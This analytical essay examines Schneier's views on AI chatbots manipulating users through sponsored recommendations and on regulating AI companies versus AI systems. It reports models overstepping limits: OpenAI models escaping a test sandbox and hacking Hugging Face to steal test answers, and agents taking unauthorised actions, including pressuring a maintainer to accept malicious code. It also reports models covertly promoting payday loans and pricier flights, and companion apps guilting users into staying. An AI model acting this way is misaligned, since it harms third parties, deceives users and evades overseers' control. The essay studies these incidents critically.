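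Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the most effective remedy they measured. It would probably be weaker outside the experiment. The model in the experiment was given both flights, whereas a real booking site chooses which flights to give the model, and a table can't include the ones the site leaves out. Asking for the cheapest option also works only if the customer cares mainly about price.

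Maier and colleagues accept that their remedy wouldn't help someone in financial distress. Wu and colleagues tested this case with a user who was short of money and asked what to do. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, and instructed the model to promote them when it believed this "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested suggested such a loan at least 60 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. In the replication, the open-weight models named a payday lender or payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies. These results are more damning than the flight results because the instruction made the user's benefit a condition, so the models can't be excused as merely obedient.

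### What people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred its users' interests from their messages and worked a relevant product into its answers. They gave each of 179 people one of three versions: without ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Even with the label, about 49 per cent noticed no advertising, a figure that seems to refer to the 58 people who had the labelled version. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions".

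People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. The groups were small, and an answer that names a product may simply seem more concrete. Still, the result suggests that users can't be relied on to sense that something is wrong. People who saw labelled ads found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

Very few participants clicked the "Sponsored" link for details. More asked the chatbot to explain the ads or stop showing them. This is a small example of the friend/service confusion, since they were complaining to the chatbot that was advertising to them.

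Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose. The 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, each picked an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the table below, detection is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored. It counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

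| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

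Choosing at random would have given about 20 per cent. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, which counts slightly against Schneier's view that conversation is what hides the agenda. The difference came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Persuasion was less effective when hidden, but it still worked much better than placement alone.

Participants in the labelled group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, but 55.5 per cent still chose one. This was down from 61.2 per cent without labels, but the drop was not statistically significant. A law that only requires companies to label sponsored recommendations might therefore change very little.

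Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they tested, although one was the Claude model that had been the most reluctant of the five quoted above to push the more expensive flight. The tasks differ, but training seems to protect users better when the operator hints at what it wants than when it gives the model an order.

Salvi and colleagues showed people accepting a chatbot's sponsored recommendations, but not that this left anyone worse off. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people who had faced persuasion kept the book about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Wu and colleagues showed models recommending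 a bad deal, but neither experiment shows how many travellers would choose a flight at twice the price because a chatbot recommended it.

### Companion apps

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the instructions, but *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined products already on the market. It looked at how six popular companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, replied to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

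The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies raised engagement after the goodbye as much as fourteenfold. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so a company that relies on them may lose customers later.

This is the best evidence that companies profit from users confusing a service with a friend, because a reply that makes users feel guilty for leaving only works if they feel they are leaving somebody. It is weaker evidence that companies designed these replies on purpose, since a model trained on human conversation could produce them without anyone at the company asking for them. But a company that measures how long its users stay has little reason to remove them.

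### Advertising in ChatGPT

Perplexity, an AI search company, started experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later. OpenAI held back at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they would appear below the answers for American users on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

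OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the example of a grocery delivery ad that might follow an answer about recipes. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that answers will stay "independent and unbiased" and conversations private. It also says it labels the ads clearly and keeps them visually separate from the answer.

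OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. Robinson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* that by June the company was showing ads in five countries and had opened a self-service system for advertisers. The marketing company Evertune, which published the article, found ads in about 13 per cent of more than 400,000 responses. In August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes since March. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October the company was using a custom language model to work out what a user wanted over several turns of conversation and to select ads accordingly.

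None of this is a kickback for a recommendation. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the official documentation of the main AI services as of May 2026. They found that the services running paid ads kept them distinct from the generated answer, and they knew of no documented commercial system that auctioned places inside the answer's text. Companies could easily adopt the behaviour that Wu and colleagues produced with one sentence, but there is no public evidence that a major chatbot company has sold its answers in this way.

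The documentation fits Schneier's warning about intimacy better. Personalised ads in ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, and Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to target ads across its other platforms. A company can therefore profit from what someone confides to a chatbot without corrupting the chatbot's answers, by selling advertisers the chance to reach that person at the right moment.

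Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first independent evidence about who sees these ads in an August 2026 audit. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below Evertune's figure, perhaps because the audit and Evertune used different prompts. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) returned to the subject in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution.

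Accounts representing poorer users were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 2 per cent for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18 per cent for $10,000. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They couldn't say what caused the income pattern, which advertisers' choices or differences in the simulated conversations could explain without any decision by OpenAI to target the poor.

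The audit also found that ads were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. The promise that ads won't influence the answers is much harder to check from outside, because a company could keep ads separate and still have its model describe advertisers slightly more favorably. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the same questions many times before and after an advertiser started buying ads, and account for every other change to the model in between.

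### Competition over trust

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Schneier posted *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay he had written with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They repeat the airline question and describe the arrival of ads as a sign that AI companies will profit from manipulating their users. As evidence that AI can persuade, they cite two research reviews that found it about as persuasive as people. They ask for stronger data rights, a data protection agency, public models, disclosure of paid endorsements and a ban on ads for dangerous products such as cigarettes. Their disclosure rule would address chatbots' failure to disclose sponsorship, which Wu and colleagues found, but Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that many people would follow the recommendation anyway.

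The essay also softens Schneier's 2023 claim that the market won't supply trustworthy AI on its own. He and Sanders now accept that a company can set itself apart by "building a trustworthy service", and that companies selling subscriptions will need to earn trust. They leave open whether such a business can make enough money.

Anthropic has promised that its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads, that advertisers won't influence its answers, and that it won't include product placements nobody asked for. Both Anthropic and OpenAI advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the consultancy Forrester, cites an analysis of social media in which Anthropic's commercials got the warmer response, while comments on OpenAI's criticised the company's plans for ads. But Forrester also concludes from its own survey that most consumers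 will put up with ads in return for free access.

At least one large company has publicly given up advertising revenue and made that a selling point, though no law required it to, and OpenAI sells subscriptions without ads. Companies do compete over the kinds of advertising that customers can see, which counts against Schneier's claim as he made it in 2023.

Companies have much less reason to compete over what customers can't see. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, users rated answers with hidden ads higher than honest ones, so a company that judged its product by user ratings would have learned to hide its ads. Fear of exposure discourages this, since participants called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. How much that fear restrains a company depends on how likely exposure is.

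Anthropic's promise is more specific than a general claim to be trustworthy, and breaking it would clearly damage the company. But the promise is still voluntary, and Altman's change of mind shows how quickly a company's view of advertising can shift when computing costs rise faster than revenue. When a company offers an ad-free service only by subscription, as OpenAI does, people who can't afford to subscribe still see ads.

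## Regulating companies or AI systems: the dispute up to 2026

Schneier wants governments to regulate AI, but he thinks most lawmakers have picked the wrong target. In 2023 he said they "try to regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them". He argued that AIs have no agency and that people build, train and control them, so some human is always responsible for what an AI does. He said this would be true in the near future, though perhaps not forever. In his view, lawmakers who restrict the AI itself make the same category error as users who take a chatbot for a friend.

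The claim that a human is always responsible could mean that some person decides everything an AI does, or that the law should hold a person liable for what an AI does, whoever decided it. Lawmakers can accept the second claim even if the first is false. For instance, the law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner tried to prevent it.

### Whom the EU AI Act binds

Schneier repeated the charge in 2025, a year after the European Union had passed its AI Act. Taken literally, the charge is wrong about the Act, which places no duties on AI systems. Its duties fall mainly on providers, which develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use an AI system in their work. A company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes on the provider's duties. Fines for the worst violations can reach 7 per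 cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

These duties, however, depend on the uses and properties of AI. Many of the strictest requirements apply to systems for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

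So Schneier is right that the Act focuses closely on AI systems, but this is not a category error. The health codes he admires bind the restaurant's owner, even though they have to specify how cold the refrigerator must be. His own proposals would also set rules for AI systems, including when an AI may affect the world and how its biases are disclosed. A ban on secret hotel commissions would make the company liable, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to test which hotels the company's AI assistant recommends.

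A better criticism of the Act is that the conditions that trigger its rules don't cover the harm Schneier cares about most. Hotel booking is not on the high-risk list. The Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and paying $30 too much for a room probably doesn't qualify. Testing the model before release would not reveal the operator's deal with the hotel either, because the deal isn't a property of the model.

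### Rules triggered by the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that regulation should start from the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training computation a poor guide to risk, partly because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute longer when it answers. Some risks also come from a company's overall conduct, such as how well it guards its research secrets and how it uses models it hasn't released. They would therefore apply the rules to companies that, for example, spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development, which would spare small developers the burden.

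This sounds like Schneier's position, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with a different problem, severe risks from the most powerful models. A company's size is a poor trigger for regulation meant to prevent the exploitation of customers. The double agent in the experiment by Wu and colleagues was a booking site with one extra sentence in its system prompt. A small travel company could do the same with a rented model and spend nothing on AI research.

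California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. It binds only companies, but one of their duties depends on how a model behaves. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

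The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Schneier asked for penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour, and this one seems too small to do that.

### Open-weight models

A developer that has released a model's parameters can't take them back. Schneier discusses this in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), where he considers having AI models report malicious users to the authorities. He writes that large companies could arrange this, but "the locally run open source models won't" do it, so the measure would gain a few months at best. Another of his July 2026 essays, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, appeared with a subtitle that called attempts at control futile and urged a turn to defence.

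The person who runs a model locally is still responsible for what it does. But that person may be anonymous, in another country and unable to pay damages, which makes the principle of human responsibility much less useful than it is against OpenAI or Google.

The difficulty is serious for cyberattacks but much smaller for hidden exploitation. If a traveller runs a model on her own computer, no operator is taking commissions behind her back, though the developer could still have trained a bias into the model. If she uses a booking site's chatbot, a regulator can find the company that runs the site, wherever that company got the model. Schneier also can't consistently want developers to keep control of every model, because he proposes public models that individuals can run themselves.

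### Liability for what a chatbot says

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) turns the claim about responsibility into the legal principle that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company that hires writers is liable for what they write, and a human agent's signature on a contract binds the company. If the law excused companies when an AI did the same work, they would have an incentive to replace people with AIs, both to save money and to avoid blame. Schneier and Sanders support the principle with two cases.

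In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

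In the German case, LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court granted a publisher and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google on 28 May. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, Google displayed an AI summary confirming the suspicion and alleging that the publisher trapped customers in unwanted subscriptions. The summary mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February, Google referred them to an online form, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text.

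Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement that makes sense by itself, like a newspaper headline, creates liability even if more research would disprove it. It added that the summaries would be far less useful if people had to check every link. Protecting Google would also have left the publisher with nobody to sue over some false statements, since the linked websites had never made them.

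Schneier and Sanders quote the court's remark that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities" as if it were the reason for holding Google responsible, but the remark comes from a later passage on free speech. There, the court gave Google's interest in expressing opinions little weight because an algorithm had produced this opinion and it was not any person's conviction. This reasoning fits Schneier's view of AI even better than the argument he uses the quotation to support.

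The ruling may also threaten Google less than the two suggest. They calculate that Google publishes 16,000 wrong summaries a second, from an error rate of 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year, but they assume that every search produces a summary. The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher in this case had complained. It ordered Google to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded no damages.

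Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Appeals over interim injunctions end at the higher regional court, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice could consider the question only after a full trial. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich court and another German court approached AI output differently, although both accepted that a provider is liable for output that counts as its own statement.

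A trademark case in Berlin, LG Berlin II (2026), comes closer to Schneier's original worry. The applicant alleged that the search company profits when its AI text leads shoppers to sellers of imitations who buy ads from the company. Liability for false statements would not cover such steering if everything the AI wrote was true.

The main objection to the principle is that it could make useful services too risky to offer. Schneier and Sanders accept this and write "We're OK with this outcome", because nothing obliges society to accommodate untrustworthy systems. They accept it too readily, since a medical chatbot that makes mistakes may still help someone who can't see a doctor. Their own comparison with doctors suggests a milder rule. A doctor is liable for wrong advice only if it was careless, and many AI services could survive under the same standard.

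If an AI is the agent of whoever deploys it, a traveller who sends her AI assistant to book a room is bound by what it does. The hotel could hold her to a non-refundable booking she never wanted. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for unwanted purchases, but their principle doesn't settle that. The traveller would need a separate claim against the company that supplied the assistant, such as one based on a duty of loyalty.

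The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, and the Munich court treated the summary as Google's own content. Neither relied on the law of agency. Their approaches fit the view that AIs aren't people better than agency law does, because likening a chatbot to an employee goes some way towards treating it as a person.

### AI agents that act against their companies' wishes

In the 2023 talk Schneier discussed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys the earth in order to make as many paper clips as possible. He called this "a weird fear" and agreed with the writer Ted Chiang that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism. The danger, on this view, comes from the aims of the companies in control. (The 2025 version keeps Chiang's point but drops the word "weird".)

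In July 2026 two OpenAI models, against the company's wishes, broke out of a sealed test environment without internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws and had switched off the filters that normally prevent attacks. OpenAI had not noticed the hack, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That week OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington asking for a quick release of the company's latest model.

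Corporate aims partly explain the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI chose to run the test without filters and its containment failed. But nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the company had nothing to gain from it. Schneier's statement that a human is always responsible therefore no longer holds as a claim about who decides what an AI does.

There have been other incidents like this. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet, 17 of them by one Anthropic model. In the worst case, the agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting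 malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

The principle of Schneier and Sanders gives an awkward result here. Under it, the institute would answer for the agents because it deployed them. But if the Anthropic model misbehaved much more often than others given the same task, its training probably contributed, and the institute didn't train it. Responsibility may have to fall on both the institute and Anthropic.

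Schneier calls such incidents "genie behavior", because the AI completes its task in a way that the person who set it never wanted. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he objects to journalists saying that AI is "going rogue", because the phrase takes responsibility away from the people giving the instructions, who often work for the AI companies. Two of his own headlines that summer had used it. This reply keeps the legal half of his claim, and California has written a version of that half into law. Since January 2026, under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

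Defendants in California may still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, but that would be difficult for a leading AI company after July. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that people in the industry had long expected such an incident. She added that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. A company may therefore be unable to solve the problem even though liability gives it a reason to.

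Schneier and Sanders would reply that a company that can't make its AI safe shouldn't sell it. But one of the two models in the July hack wasn't yet on sale. The EU's Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, while SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The hack therefore strengthens Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for rules that cover everything a developer does, including its work on unreleased models.

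*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the text of Schneier's August keynote at the hacker conference DEF CON, raises the harder problem of AI systems that find hacks. He uses "hack" broadly, for anything that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose, such as a tax loophole. Someone could tell an AI to look for loopholes, but an AI could also find one unasked while pursuing an ordinary goal. Schneier considers the unprompted case worse "because we might never know it happened". In one of his examples, a researcher was training a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

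He then turns to Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the tests might find the same trick, unless someone had forbidden it. At Volkswagen, people knew about the cheating, and American courts sent two employees to prison. If an AI had designed the software, perhaps nobody would have had the guilty intent that criminal law usually requires. A regulator could still penalise the company for the pollution, because emissions limits don't depend on intent. But someone would first have to measure the cars' emissions on the road, which is how researchers uncovered the real fraud.

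Schneier also sees a problem with rules in general. According to the summary of the keynote in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), lawmakers designed existing institutions for a world in which only humans looked for loopholes, and legislatures are far too slow to close loopholes the way software companies patch code. But he doesn't always rank the dangers in the same order, and in September he wrote that he was much more worried about human hackers using AI than about AI acting autonomously.

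Schneier's technical proposal is a "genie coefficient", which *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) defines as how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), he hopes that companies will compete for good scores, as they do on tests of coding and reasoning. The coefficient measures the AI system, whether or not the law then regulates the company. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum score for agents that can spend money and fine companies whose agents exceed it. But companies would learn to do well on a published test, as Volkswagen did, so the regulator would have to keep some of the tasks secret.

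### Money in politics and the law that already exists

Schneier admitted in 2025 that governments struggle to regulate corporations, and he has since grown more pessimistic about whether they will act. In his July 2026 essay on the OpenAI hack, as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), he called global regulation necessary but seemingly impossible, and predicted that the AI companies' money would neuter national regulation in the United States. That November, in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), he listed liability for AI companies, the break-up of technology monopolies, taxes, regulation and public AI as remedies, but wrote that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done."

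California's record partly supports Schneier. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which many AI companies and investors had opposed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53, a weaker bill that mostly requires disclosure, passed a year later. Anthropic supported it, so the industry doesn't always use its money to fight regulation.

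Some of what Schneier wants doesn't depend on new legislation. The Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to Air Canada, and the Munich court used long-standing German rules protecting reputations. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

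The commission is questioning companies about how their AI systems behave, so its inquiry covers both companies and AI systems, which Schneier's slogan presents as alternatives. The same power would cover a chatbot that promoted hotels in exchange for secret payments, because hiding a payment can deceive customers even if everything the chatbot says about the hotel is true. But the commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Companies therefore have little reason to comply before they are caught.
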